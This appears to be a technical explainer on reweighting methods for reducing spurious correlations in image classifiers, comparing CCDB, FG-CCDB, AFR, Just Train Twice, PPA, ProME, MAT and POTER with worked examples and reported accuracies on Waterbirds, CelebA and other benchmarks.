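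An image gets more weight if its features are uncommon in its own class but common in the others. For example, a waterbird on land gets more weight because waterbirds are rarely on land and landbirds often are. A waterbird in a hat would also be unusual, but if landbirds never wore hats, giving that image more weight would not make the two classes more alike.

Nobody knows the full distributions that the KL divergence requires. Zhao and colleagues therefore approximate each one by a normal distribution and replace the divergence with the *2-Wasserstein distance*, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. For class k they use the square of this distance:

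‖μₖ − μ‖² + trace(Cₖ + C − 2(C^½ Cₖ C^½)^½).

Here μₖ and Cₖ are the weighted mean and covariance of the features in class k, and μ and C are the mean and covariance over all images. With a single feature, this simplifies to

(μₖ − μ)² + (σₖ − σ)²,

where σₖ and σ are the standard deviations.

Suppose a class has 90 images with z = +1 and 10 with z = −1, while the whole dataset has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The class has mean 0.8 and standard deviation 0.6, so its distance from the dataset is 0.8² + (0.6 − 1)² = 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80. If each of the 10 images has nine times the weight of each of the 90, each value of z has half the total weight. The class then has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the distance is zero.

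CCDB averages this distance over the classes and finds the weights that minimise it. It keeps μ and C fixed at their unweighted values. If they could change with the weights, the method could make the classes match by giving all the weight to images with water backgrounds, and the network would learn nothing from those with land backgrounds.

The distance does not depend on how the feature axes are oriented, which helps when features are mixed. If the features are s + b and s − b, the distance for either class is 8 − 8√(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of the class's weight on majority images. This distance is smallest at p = 1/2, so CCDB finds the correct weights here, where decorrelation fails.

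The smallest distance in this case is 4, not zero, because the two features together completely determine the label, the type of bird. The formula p(y)/p(y|z) would therefore leave all the weights equal. CCDB can still improve the balance because it only moves the means and covariances closer together.

### How CCDB limits its weights

CCDB gives each image i a number sᵢ and turns the numbers into weights with a softmax within each class:

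wᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ),

where the sum runs over the images in the class. The weights are positive and add up to 1 in every class, so all classes have the same total weight. This takes care of the label-entropy term without a separate calculation.

To keep the optimisation stable, Zhao and colleagues restrict each sᵢ to the range from −T to T, so the largest possible ratio between two weights in the same class is e^T / e^(−T) = e^(2T). They use T = 2 for the two artificial datasets, which limits the ratio to e⁴, or about 55, and T = 1.5 for the others, which limits it to e³, or about 20.

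We can compare these limits with the ratios needed for exact balance, assuming the features follow the nuisance perfectly. For the artificial datasets, the calculation also assumes minority images are spread evenly over the nine other colours or types of damage.

| Dataset and class | Ratio needed for exact balance | Largest ratio CCDB allows |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA, blond hair | 12 | 20 |
| Waterbirds, waterbirds | 54 | 20 |
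| Artificial datasets, 5% minority examples | 171 | 55 |
| Artificial datasets, 1% minority examples | 891 | 55 |

On Waterbirds, 74% of training images show land, so exact balance would put 74% of the waterbirds' weight on the 56 waterbird images with land, but the limit allows only about 52%. With 1% minority examples in Coloured MNIST, the colour matches the digit in at least 64% of the weighted data, compared with 10% under independence. CCDB still reached 88% accuracy here, so removing only part of the correlation can be enough. Do and colleagues' best cap also fell well short of full independence.

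The best limit, T, depends on how strongly the nuisance correlates with the label. Zhao and colleagues tried values from 0.5 to 3 and found that about 1.5 worked best on Waterbirds. On Corrupted CIFAR-10 with less than 5% minority examples, about 2.5 worked better, which allows a ratio of 148. T is therefore hard to choose when the nuisance is unknown, because the strength of the correlation is also unknown.

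The limit also gives little protection against leakage when T = 2. In the earlier example, the features recorded both the background and a shape rule that was right 85% of the time. Exact balance required a ratio of 51 and made the shape rule useless. The limit of 55 at T = 2 allows those weights, while a limit of 20 would rule them out.

CCDB loads the features of all training images at once and computes the weights in 1,000 optimisation steps. These steps need only means and covariances. On one graphics processor, the computation took 39 seconds for Waterbirds and just under four minutes for CelebA.

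### The weights CCDB learned

Zhao and colleagues used the true group labels to examine the weights after training. On CelebA and Waterbirds, blond men, waterbirds on land and landbirds on water received roughly ten times the weight of the majority groups. This is close to the ratio of 12 needed for exact balance for blond men, but well below the 54 needed for waterbirds on land. On the two artificial datasets, minority examples had relatively high weights and majority examples had weights near zero.

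Zhao and colleagues also measured how strongly each feature correlated with the nuisance and with the label, using test data in which the two were unrelated. Most features of the ERM network correlated strongly with the nuisance and weakly with the label. After training with CCDB's weights, this pattern reversed. They show the change only in plots, so its exact size is unclear.

Zhao and colleagues wrote in an earlier abstract that the method dismantles spurious correlations. In the version presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, they write only that it mitigates them. The limits on the weights support the more modest wording.

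### Why a single normal distribution is too coarse

CCDB compares only means and covariances, so it can miss differences between distributions that share both. Suppose a feature is −1 in half of the images with a forest background and +1 in the other half. In images with a lake background, the feature is 0 in three quarters, −2 in one eighth and +2 in one eighth. The feature has mean 0 and variance 1 for both backgrounds.

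If 90% of waterbirds are on lakes and 90% of landbirds are in forests, the feature has mean 0 and variance 1 in each class and in the whole dataset. CCDB's distance is then already zero without any change to the weights, even though the feature identifies the background of every image.

Zhao and Zhang (2026) argue in *Fine-Grained Class-Conditional Distribution Balancing for Debiased Learning* that real classes often have several clusters of this kind. Their method, FG-CCDB, replaces the normal distributions with counts. It sorts the training images into *pseudo-groups* (groups inferred by an algorithm instead of annotated by a person) and computes one weight per pseudo-group.

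### Multi-stage retraining

FG-CCDB forms the pseudo-groups using a network that predicts the nuisance. It first trains an ordinary classifier on a random 10% of the images and applies it to the whole training set. Within each class, it keeps the half of the images on which the classifier is most confident and trains a new network on them. Zhao and Zhang repeat this selection and retraining three times by default.

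Classifiers tend to be more confident about majority examples, so each selection should leave fewer minority examples in the training data. In the example of 1,000 images, 450 of the 500 waterbirds are on water. If the first classifier is more confident about those 450, the selected 250 will contain no waterbirds on land. A network trained on such data will probably learn little besides the background.

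The idea resembles BiasEnsemble, but FG-CCDB keeps a fixed share of each class instead of using several networks to vote on each image. The best share depends on how common the majority examples are. Zhao and Zhang measured how well the final network identified the smallest group, using the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1:

| Dataset | Lowest share of majority examples in any class | F1, keeping 30% | F1, keeping 50% | F1, keeping 70% |
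|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 95% | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Waterbirds | 95% | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| CelebA | 52% | 0.32 | 0.47 | 0.40 |

Keeping 70% works best when nearly all examples are majority examples. In CelebA, only 52% of the people without blond hair are women, so any 70% of them must include many men. Zhao and Zhang chose 50% as a compromise, because the true share is unknown without group labels. The scores also show that the pseudo-groups are far from perfect.

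The size of the first random subset matters too. The final pseudo-groups were accurate when the subset contained 20% of the data or less, and much less accurate at 50%. CCDB did best with subsets of 30% to 50%, but it has no later stages to remove minority examples. Most of the improvement in FG-CCDB's final accuracy came from the first round of selection and retraining.

### One weight for each cell

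The last biased network predicts a class for every training image. FG-CCDB uses this prediction as the nuisance value and counts how often it occurs with each true label. The counts form a *confusion matrix*, in which each cell is a pseudo-group. FG-CCDB treats images on the diagonal, where prediction and label agree, as majority examples and the rest as minority examples.

A cell may not correspond to a single recognisable nuisance. If the network mistakes some landbirds for waterbirds because of water and others because of a boat, both sets go into the same cell. As with uLA's probe, the number of nuisance values cannot exceed the number of classes. On UrbanCars, a dataset with two shortcuts, FG-CCDB's accuracy fell by 4.9 points when the background and a nearby object were both misleading, while ERM's fell by 69.2 points.

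For images with predicted class i and true label j, Zhao and Zhang define the cell's weight as

Wᵢⱼ = qᵢ / Pᵢⱼ,

where qᵢ is the share of all images with predicted class i and Pᵢⱼ is their share among images with label j. This equals p(z)/p(z|y), which by Bayes' rule is the same as p(y)/p(y|z). If the biased network follows the background exactly, the 1,000 images get the same weights as before, 5/9 and 5. The calculation needs no optimisation and no stored features, and it would work in the example with forests and lakes.

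FG-CCDB's published formula divides each of these values again by the number of images in the cell. For the 1,000 images, this gives (5/9)/450 for a majority image and 5/50 for a minority image, a ratio of 81 instead of nine. Minority images would then carry 90% of the total weight, so the background rule would be right only 10% of the time. This would reverse the spurious correlation instead of removing it, and the mutual information between background and label would be the same as before weighting.

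The published formula seems at least partly deliberate. Zhao and Zhang say their weights are more aggressive than group balancing, with a ratio of up to 1,000 between the largest and smallest weights instead of 100. With the true groups in Waterbirds, the formula gives a ratio of about 1,200, compared with 62 for group balancing. Zhao and Zhang argue that equalising the groups' total weights is not enough because majority groups are more varied.

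The method still performed well. Using the true groups instead of the predicted ones changed its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA by at most 1.2 points, although average accuracy on CelebA rose by 3.4 points. But if the experiments used the published formula, these results do not show that the benefit comes from matching the distributions exactly. It may come from emphasising minority examples more strongly than exact matching would.

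Zhao and Zhang acknowledge that the biased network's errors may not reveal the nuisance on every dataset. CelebA has only one small group, blond men, while people without blond hair are split almost equally between men and women. In CivilComments, majority groups dominate one class and minority groups appear in the other. The method relies on a confusion matrix with majority examples on the diagonal and minority examples elsewhere, and neither dataset produces that pattern.

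## Can clusters, margins or errors find the rare examples instead?

CCDB and FG-CCDB first train a network to follow the nuisance. Many other methods use simpler signals from a trained network, such as which images it gets wrong, how confident it is, or which images have similar features. Some turn the signal into a weight for every example, while others use it to select a subset or sort the examples into pseudo-groups. All of them carry the same risk, because an image can be difficult for the network to classify for reasons unrelated to the nuisance.

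### Clusters within a class

GEORGE (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) is the earliest of these methods. According to Qiu and colleagues, it clusters the features of an ERM network, then runs group DRO with the clusters as pseudo-groups in place of annotated groups.

Seo, Lee and Han (2021), in *Unsupervised Learning of Debiased Representations with Pseudo-Attributes*, also cluster the features, separately for each class, but their method (BPA) turns the clusters into weights. Every example in cluster k gets the weight

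ωₖ = (average loss in cluster k) / Nₖ,

where Nₖ is the number of examples in the cluster. The loss comes from the network in training, so the weights change as it learns. GEORGE responds only to a cluster's average loss, while BPA also responds to its size.

Suppose the clusters match the four groups in the example of 1,000 images. If the average loss is the same in every cluster, a minority image gets nine times the weight of a majority image, which is the correct ratio. If the loss on minority images is five times as high, the ratio is 45, and it falls towards nine as the network improves on those images. A small cluster that the network already fits well gets little extra weight.

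None of this works if the clusters follow core features. Suppose the 500 waterbirds form one cluster of 400 gulls and another of 100 pelicans, with 90% of each on water. Giving each pelican four times the weight of a gull balances the two species, but 90% of the total weight is still on water, so the background rule works as well as before. If instead 95% of one cluster and 85% of the other are on water, no cluster weights can bring the overall share below 85%. Clusters of species would be useful for GEORGE's original purpose of protecting hidden subclasses, whether or not a spurious correlation was involved.

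Seo and colleagues had some reason to expect better clusters, because a network they trained to recognise hair colour in CelebA placed blond women close together in its features, and did the same for men without blond hair. They tested BPA on 22 CelebA tasks with gender as the nuisance. Worst-group accuracy averaged 39.9% for ordinary training, 69.8% for BPA and 69.7% for group DRO with the true groups. Group DRO's average is easier to match because it did badly on a few tasks, such as heavy make-up (21.4%). On blond hair, group DRO reached 87.9%, compared with 82.5% for BPA.

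### Errors and disagreements

Learning from failure, which assigns a weight to every example, worked well on artificial datasets. But Seo and colleagues found that it averaged only 21.9% on the 22 CelebA tasks, well below ordinary training. A variant that fine-tuned only the last layer of an ordinary network reached 47.9%, so part of the problem may come from training a whole network with these weights.

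Just Train Twice, from Liu and colleagues, selects a subset instead, namely the first model's errors on the training set. Its second model then minimises

λ · (total loss on the errors) + (total loss on all other examples).

All errors get the same weight, however badly the first model did on them. If the first model always predicts the class that matches the background, its errors in the example of 1,000 images are the 100 minority images, and λ = 9 gives the correct weights.

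A more realistic first model might misclassify 80 of the minority images and 45 of the majority images. With λ = 9, the background rule would still be right for 63% of the total weight. Raising λ to 20 reduces this to 52%, but it puts 900 units of weight on 45 majority images that are merely difficult. Mislabelled images cause the same problem, since they also tend to be among the errors.

The errors also depend on how long the first model trains. Early in training it gets almost everything wrong, but if it trains for too long it fits every example and leaves no errors to collect. Liu and colleagues therefore tune the number of epochs.

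LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar introduced selective last-layer finetuning (SELF) in 2023, which uses disagreement between two models instead of errors to select examples. One version compares a fully trained network with an earlier checkpoint, selects the held-out examples on which their predictions differ most, and refits the last layer on them. It assumes that the network learns the nuisance early and the core features later.

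Suppose the early checkpoint follows the background and the final network follows the shape rule, which is right 85% of the time. In the example of 1,000 images, they disagree on 85 minority images and 135 majority images. Minority images make up 39% of the images they disagree on, compared with 10% of the full set. This subset leaves out the 15 hardest minority images, which both models get wrong.

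### Weights based on confidence

Automatic feature reweighting (AFR), from Qiu and colleagues (2023), replaces the yes-or-no signal of an error with the first model's confidence in the true label. It trains an ordinary network on 80% of the training set until the network fits those images almost perfectly. The other 20% then show where it fails. If p̂ᵢ is the probability the network gives to the true label of held-out image i, AFR gives that image the weight

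μᵢ = β(yᵢ) · exp(−γp̂ᵢ) / Σⱼ β(yⱼ) · exp(−γp̂ⱼ).

Here β(y) is one divided by the number of held-out images with label y, which corrects for classes of different sizes. The sum runs over all held-out images, so the weights add up to 1. The setting γ controls how quickly the weight falls as confidence rises. AFR then refits only the last layer with these weights, and a penalty keeps the new layer close to the original.

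Within a class, the ratio between two weights can't exceed e^γ. If the network gives the true label a probability of 0.9 on majority images and 0.1 on minority images, the correct ratio of nine requires a γ of about 2.75. With γ = 8, the ratio would be about 600, and minority images would carry almost 99% of the weight.

On the real Waterbirds data, γ = 4.4 brought the groups' shares of the held-out weight to between 15% and 31%.

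Qiu and colleagues reported these worst-group accuracies, with settings chosen on annotated validation data:

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 72.6% | 47.2% | 67.9% | 57.4% | 4.4% |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% | 52.3% |
| AFR | 90.4% | 82.0% | 73.4% | 68.7% | 56.0% |

AFR did better than Just Train Twice on four of the five datasets. It also added only about 6% to ordinary training time, compared with 205% for Just Train Twice.

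The exact formula made little difference. Two other functions that decrease as confidence rises gave 89.3% and 89.1% on Waterbirds. The choice of γ mattered more. In a test with no other tuning, γ = 8 gave 84.1% on Waterbirds but only 61.0% on CelebA, where γ = 2 gave 81.1%.

### Why AFR could not balance CelebA

AFR's weights were far from balanced on CelebA for every value of γ that Qiu and colleagues tried. At low γ, AFR gave images of blond men too little weight, and at high γ it gave images of blond women so much that accuracy fell for people without blond hair. Refitting the same last layer with the true groups balanced gave a worst-group accuracy of 86%, so the features were not the main problem.

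A different formula would probably not have helped much. The small network that Qiu and colleagues trained with group labels also failed to balance the groups, and it learned a function close to AFR's exponential curve. This suggests that AFR was already using the available information well.

The network's failure doesn't prove that no balancing formula exists, but one is hard to find because the training set has 22,880 blond women and only 1,387 blond men. If the weight depends only on the label and the model's confidence, blond men can match the total weight of blond women only if there are at least as many men as women at some level of confidence. Suppose the model misclassifies half of the men and 10% of the women. Its errors then include about 694 men and 2,288 women, so men would have only 23% of the weight even if all of it were split equally among the errors.

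The main argument for using richer features is that a method that uses the whole representation, such as CCDB, can give a blond man and a blond woman different weights even if the model is equally confident about both. However, such a method also risks leakage of core features.

The limit also applies only to weights computed from this model's output. *Correct-N-Contrast*, a 2022 method, instead uses a first model's predictions to choose pairs of images. It then trains a second network to give similar features to images with the same label but different predictions. It scored 88.8% on CelebA, almost seven points above AFR.

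*Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) introduces MARLA, which combines confidence with the representation. MARLA gives each held-out example a weight proportional to exp(γ(1 − p̂)), which is AFR's formula without the class correction. It then finds the few directions in which the weighted features vary most and lets the classifier change only along them. These may just be the directions in which all the examples vary most, so MARLA isn't guaranteed to find the nuisance.

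On intensive-care records, MARLA raised worst-group accuracy from 72.1% to 78.2% without using subgroup labels to choose settings. On a registry of heart patients, it gained only 0.9 points, but AFR and Just Train Twice fell well below ERM. The groups in these two datasets are under-represented patients, so the results are only indirect evidence about spurious correlations.

### Distance from the class centre

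*Let Samples Speak* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses the features of an ERM network to look for minority examples. It averages the features of each class to get the class's *centroid*, and treats an image as a minority example if its features are closer to another class's centroid than to its own class's. This divides each class into two pseudo-groups.

To see when this works, suppose an image has features (B·b, s), where b is again +1 for water and −1 for land, and s is +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird. B is the strength of the background feature relative to the bird feature. If 90% of the birds are on their usual background, the centroids are (0.8B, 1) for waterbirds and (−0.8B, −1) for landbirds. A waterbird on land lies at (−B, 1), which is closer to the landbird centroid if B is greater than about 1.12.

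The general condition is (2ρ − 1)B² > 1, where ρ is the share of majority examples and B is the strength of the background feature relative to the bird feature. With ρ = 0.6, the background feature would have to be more than 2.24 times as strong as the bird feature. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method may not suit weaker biases. It may also pick out a waterbird that simply looks like a landbird.

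Their method then averages the centroids of the two pseudo-groups in each class. In this example, the background part of the waterbird average is zero instead of 0.8B. The method rescales and shifts each feature to bring all the images in a class closer to this average. It then trains a new classifier on equal numbers of images from the two kinds of pseudo-group.

It scored 91.1% on the worst Waterbirds group and 84.3% on CelebA, slightly better than AFR. But Li and colleagues fit the rescaling to the validation set, which in Waterbirds divides each type of bird equally between land and water. That balance may have helped, but it can't fully explain the result, because replacing the pseudo-groups with random ones reduced accuracy to 74.0%.

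On CheXpert, the worst-group score was 70.2%, compared with 31.2% for ERM and 60.4% for Just Train Twice. But when Li and colleagues made gender the label in CelebA and hair colour the nuisance, worst-group accuracy rose only from 90.6% to 92.4%, and average accuracy fell by 2.8 points.

### Removing the class direction

A better first model can make more informative errors. Zhu, Cui and colleagues build one using CLIP in *Project-Probe-Aggregate* (PPA, CVPR 2025). CLIP is trained on images and their captions and represents pictures and phrases in the same feature space, so a phrase such as "a photo of a waterbird" corresponds to a direction in the image features.

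PPA puts the directions for all the class names in the rows of a matrix Z and removes them from the image features x:

Πx, where Π = I − Zᵀ(ZZᵀ)⁻¹Z.

It then trains a linear classifier on what remains. With less information about the bird, the classifier should rely more on the background. Zhu and colleagues prove this for linear regression, provided the nuisance is positively correlated with the removed features' contribution to the prediction. For example, suppose the label equals s and the background b agrees with it 90% of the time. A regression on both s and b gives b a coefficient of zero, but a regression on b alone gives it a coefficient of 0.8.

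The method assumes that the class names point to core features, which is doubtful for Waterbirds. When CLIP classifies the images by comparing them directly with the class names, its worst-group accuracy is 54.2% with one image encoder and 26.5% with a larger one, so the directions for the names probably also contain some information about the background.

PPA sorts the images into pseudo-groups by their label and whether the biased classifier got them right. It then trains a second linear classifier to predict the pseudo-group, with a logit adjustment like uLA's but based on the size of each pseudo-group. Finally, it adds the second classifier's coefficients for the pseudo-groups in each class to get an ordinary bird classifier.

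On the Waterbirds training set, the biased classifier's errors included 80.4% of the worst group (45 of the 56 waterbirds on land), compared with 78.6% (44 of 56) for Just Train Twice. Precision improved more, from 24.1% to 44.3%.

Zhu and colleagues report these worst-group accuracies with the smaller image encoder:

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 7.9% | 11.9% |
| AFR | 48.4% | 53.4% |
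| Just Train Twice | 61.7% | 60.2% |
| PPA without removing the class directions | 81.6% | 70.0% |
| PPA | 84.3% | 91.1% |
| PPA with the true groups | 86.8% | 91.5% |

Removing the class directions added 21 points on CelebA and brought the result close to the one obtained with the true groups. PPA forms its pseudo-groups from only a label and an error, and this kind of information was not enough in AFR's CelebA test. PPA's success suggests that it can be enough if the model that makes the errors follows the nuisance closely.

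### Splitting at the median margin

*ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) splits the training set into two environments. After a short period of ordinary training, it computes an average direction for each class, called a *prototype*. An image's *margin* is its cosine similarity to its own class's prototype minus its similarity to the other prototype. Images at or below the median margin form one environment, and the rest form the other.

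ProME outputs these two pseudo-groups, not weights. It continues training with penalties for differences between the environments, including differences in average loss.

With two classes, the margin is proportional to the score that ProME's classifier gives the true label. Sorting by margin is therefore the same as sorting by that classifier's confidence, so the margin contains no more information than the signal AFR uses. The split also depends on the label, so like EIIL's split, it can make a core feature seem unstable.

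Wang and colleagues report that on Waterbirds, minority examples made up 68% of the low-margin environment and 1% of the high-margin one. These figures appear to come from test images, where half of each type of bird is on the unusual background. Only 5% of the training images are minority examples, so they can make up at most about 10% of the low-margin half of the training set.

A separate measurement on the training set is more useful. It averages the share of minority examples with margins below the median and the share of majority examples with margins above it. The result was 0.74, out of a possible maximum of about 0.76, which implies that roughly 95% of the minority examples were in the lower half. They still made up only about a tenth of the images there, so a median split on the margin finds most minority examples but mixes them with many majority examples.

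Wang and colleagues also compared several ways of dividing Waterbirds, with three runs of each. ProME's final step refits the last layer on annotated validation data, so the table shows worst-group accuracy before and after that step:

| How the environments were formed | Before refitting | After refitting |
|---|---|---|
| Margin, from the network in training | 78.9% | 90.3% |
| Loss, from the network in training | 81.2% | 91.6% |
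| Margin, from a separate fixed network | 69.0% | 90.6% |
| Margin, from the network in training, without penalties | 73.0% | 90.7% |

Before refitting, using the network being trained scored about 10 points higher than using a fixed one, and the penalties added about six points. Splitting by loss did at least as well as splitting by margin. After refitting, all four versions were within 1.3 points of each other, so ProME's high final accuracy on Waterbirds is weak evidence that splitting by margin helps.

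## When does reweighting fail?

Reweighting can produce a poor classifier even if we know the background of every image and compute the weights exactly. A few photographs get much of the weight, and a large network can memorise them. Wrong labels or a second nuisance variable can also put the weight on the wrong images.

### Too few effective examples

Large weights make averages noisier, and the *effective sample size* measures by how much:

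n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ².

The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted images whose average would be about as noisy as the weighted average. It is n when all n weights are equal and 1 when one image has all the weight.

The earlier figure of 360 for the example of 1,000 images comes from this formula. The weights of 5/9 and 5 add up to 1,000 and their squares to about 2,778, and 1,000²/2,778 = 360. Removing the correlation completely therefore costs almost two thirds of the sample. A weaker correction costs much less:

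| Weight of a minority image relative to a majority image | Effective sample size | Accuracy of the background rule on the weighted data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 90% |
| 3 | 800 | 75% |
| 9 | 360 | 50% |
| 20 | 206 | 31% |

This may be partly why methods that limit their weights, such as CCDB, can do well without fully balancing the data. Group-balanced subsampling wastes even more data than exact weights, because it would keep only 50 images from each group, or 200 in total.

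For the Waterbirds training set of 4,795 images, weighting each image by p(y)/p(y|z) gives an effective sample size of about 1,190. Giving all four groups the same total weight reduces it to about 650. FG-CCDB's published formula, applied to the true groups, would reduce it to about 110, because the 56 waterbirds on land would receive 70% of the total weight.

These figures are only a rough guide, since they assume that every image is equally noisy. They also aren't broken down by group. The network has only 56 photographs of waterbirds on land to learn from, however large their weights are.

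The usual remedies are to cap the weights or to restrict what the model can fit, as Makar and colleagues do with their distance penalty. Collecting more minority examples works better where possible. Adding 50 images to each minority group in the example would raise the effective sample size from 360 to about 655.

### Networks that fit every example

Weights matter most when a model can't fit all the training data, because they influence which examples it gets wrong. A large network can often classify every training image correctly, so the weights matter less.

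To see what happens to the weights, let m be an example's *margin*, here the score for the true label minus the score for the other label. Once the network fits the example well, its loss is approximately e^(−m). Multiplying this by a weight w gives

w · e^(−m) = e^(−(m − log w)).

A weight of 9 therefore has the same effect as reducing the margin by log 9, or about 2.2. This is a large change if margins are around 5. But a network that already classifies every training example correctly can keep lowering its loss by scaling up its scores, and once margins reach 100, a difference of 2.2 hardly matters.

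Soudry and colleagues proved in 2017 that the decision boundary of a linear classifier approaches the one that leaves the widest gap between the classes. That boundary depends on where the training examples lie, not on their weights. Repeating examples instead of weighting them doesn't change the boundary either, because the copies lie in the same place.

In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2019) tested whether the effect of importance weights also fades in ordinary deep networks. They trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs using 5,000 small photographs of each, weighting the two classes at ratios from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the networks classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, the weights no longer had a clear effect on that number.

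The effect also faded when they fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, to recognise paraphrases. The most heavily weighted models took over 100 passes through the training data to settle, while people usually fine-tune BERT for three or four. Weights can therefore still have a large effect in ordinary use, but the size of that effect depends on when training stops.

An L2 penalty, which discourages large coefficients, preserved some of the effect of reweighting, but dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not. This fits the explanation above, because only the L2 penalty stops the scores from growing. A residual network also kept some of the effect after 1,000 passes, but only with batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network. Byrd and Lipton could not explain why batch normalisation made this difference.

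They also removed some of the training images from one class and tried to compensate with weights. Removing the images clearly changed the predictions, but the weights failed to correct the imbalance. Subsampling may therefore have a more lasting effect than weighting, despite its smaller effective sample size. These experiments weighted whole classes, so they are only indirect evidence about weighting groups.

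Spurious correlations appear to raise the same problem. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2025) notes that, according to the original group DRO paper, the method often needs unusually strong regularisation or early stopping and can perform like ERM without them. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020), Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues studied why spurious correlations do more harm in overparameterised models, which have more parameters than needed to fit the training data.

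### What memorisation replaces

Bayat and colleagues used simulated data to study what a network learns when it fits the minority examples. Each example had a core feature and a nuisance feature, and the nuisance agreed with the label 90% of the time. They gave the nuisance a larger scale to make it easier to learn. In one version of the data, each example also had many random features of its own, like the irrelevant details of a photograph.

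Without the random features, the model first learned the nuisance and then had to use the core feature to fit the minority examples, so it did well on new data. With them, it could memorise the minority examples instead. Its training loss fell to zero before it learned to rely on the core feature, and it failed on new minority examples.

A version of this result has been proved for linear models with a very weak L2 penalty. If there are enough random features and the nuisance is strong enough, the model classifies every training example correctly, but its predictions on new examples almost always follow the nuisance.

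Reweighting an example has little effect once the network has memorised it. If the network assigns the true label a probability of 0.999, the loss is about 0.001, and a weight of 5 raises it only to about 0.005.

Real images show signs of the same behaviour. Bayat and colleagues estimated how much each Waterbirds training image affected the network's prediction for that same image. Under ERM, the effect was larger for minority images, which suggests that the network had memorised more of them.

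Their remedy, *memorisation-aware training* (MAT), combines cross-fitting with a logit adjustment like uLA's. Two biased networks train on different halves of the training set, and each makes predictions for the other half. MAT uses these predictions and the true labels to estimate a probability p_ho(y|x) for each label y, and adds log p_ho(y|x) to the main classifier's score for that label during training.

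When validation group labels were used to choose settings, MAT's worst-group accuracy was 88.1% on Waterbirds, 90.5% on CelebA, 74.6% on MultiNLI and 74.0% on CivilComments. It exceeded AFR's published results on every dataset except Waterbirds.

Bayat and colleagues argue that shifting the scores has a more lasting effect than weighting the loss. In a test with 100 simulated points, the weighted model ended up at the widest-gap boundary, while the model with shifted scores did not. But the shift in that test grew with the model's coefficients, whereas MAT's shift stays fixed during training. By the calculation above, a fixed shift acts like a weight once the network fits the data well, so its effect should fade too. MAT also stops training early, which may explain part of its success.

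### Mislabelled examples

A network may also have to memorise an image because its label is wrong. If someone labels a landbird on land as a waterbird, the background contradicts the label, just as it does for a real waterbird on land. A model that relies on the background will classify both birds as landbirds, which disagrees with both labels.

Even a low rate of labelling errors can produce many false minority examples, because there are many more majority images to mislabel. Suppose 10% of the labels in the example of 1,000 images are wrong. Of the images whose background contradicts their label, 90 are correctly labelled minority images and 90 are mislabelled majority images. In the real Waterbirds data, the same error rate would leave about 50 correctly labelled waterbirds on land and 350 landbirds on land mislabelled as waterbirds.

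Extra weight then increases the influence of the wrong labels. With 20% wrong labels in the example, 180 mislabelled majority images would look like minority images, compared with 80 correctly labelled minority images. Giving each of these 260 images nine times the weight of the others would put 53% of the total weight on wrong labels.

Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, measured this effect by flipping training labels at random. They compared their own method, POTER, with several others. KNN-RAD first corrects labels by comparing each example with its nearest neighbours, and END uses the model's uncertainty to choose examples. The table shows worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, with the figures for Just Train Twice and END taken from an earlier paper:

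| Method | No added noise | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just Train Twice | 84.6% | 56.5% | 6.0% | 2.7% |
| AFR | 88.3% | 58.7% | 61.2% | 52.9% |
| Group DRO | 90.6% | 72.9% | 54.3% | 52.2% |
| KNN-RAD | 91.0% | 82.4% | 74.7% | 68.9% |
| END | 82.8% | 84.2% | 83.2% | 81.8% |
| POTER | 90.9% | 89.4% | 87.9% | 85.3% |

Just Train Twice selects the examples that a first model misclassifies, and it collapsed once a fifth of the labels were wrong. Group DRO also lost almost 40 points, even though it had group labels for the training set, because it too gives more weight to groups with high loss.

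### How POTER computes its weights

POTER compares the training images with a *reference set* instead of using a model's errors. The reference set consists of validation images with correct labels and known groups. In the standard setting, it contains only minority examples, which for Waterbirds are 466 landbirds on water and 133 waterbirds on land.

The method takes features from a network pretrained on ImageNet and compares images only within the same labelled class. It then uses *optimal transport* to find how to move the distribution of a class's training images onto the distribution of its reference images with the smallest average squared distance, where cᵢⱼ is the squared distance between the features of training image i and reference image j.

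The weights come from the *dual potentials* of this problem. These are numbers fᵢ for the training images and gⱼ for the reference images that maximise

average of fᵢ + average of gⱼ, subject to fᵢ + gⱼ ≤ cᵢⱼ for every pair.

The potential fᵢ measures how the total cost would change if more of the training distribution were located at image i. It is high for images far from the reference set and for images in crowded regions, where there are more training images than nearby reference images can absorb. POTER turns the potentials into weights with

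wᵢ = exp(−fᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(−fⱼ/τ),

where a smaller τ makes the weights more unequal. This formula gives the best trade-off between putting weight on images with low potentials and keeping the weights close to equal. In practice, POTER uses a faster approximate version of optimal transport, puts the potentials of different classes on the same scale, gives each class the same total weight and caps the largest weights.

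For a simple case, describe each image by two features, one for the background and one for the bird, each equal to +1 or −1. If the reference images for the waterbird class are all identical waterbirds on land, the potential of a training image is just its squared distance from them. With τ = 1.82, the images labelled "waterbird" get these weights:

| What the image shows | Potential | Weight relative to a waterbird on land |
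|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on land | 0 | 1 |
| Waterbird on water | 4 | 1/9 |
| Landbird on land, mislabelled | 4 | 1/9 |
| Landbird on water, mislabelled | 8 | 1/81 |

The mislabelled landbird on land now gets the same low weight as an ordinary majority image. But this works only if the pretrained features distinguish the birds clearly. If the bird feature were half as strong, that image's potential would fall to 1, and its weight would rise to 0.58.

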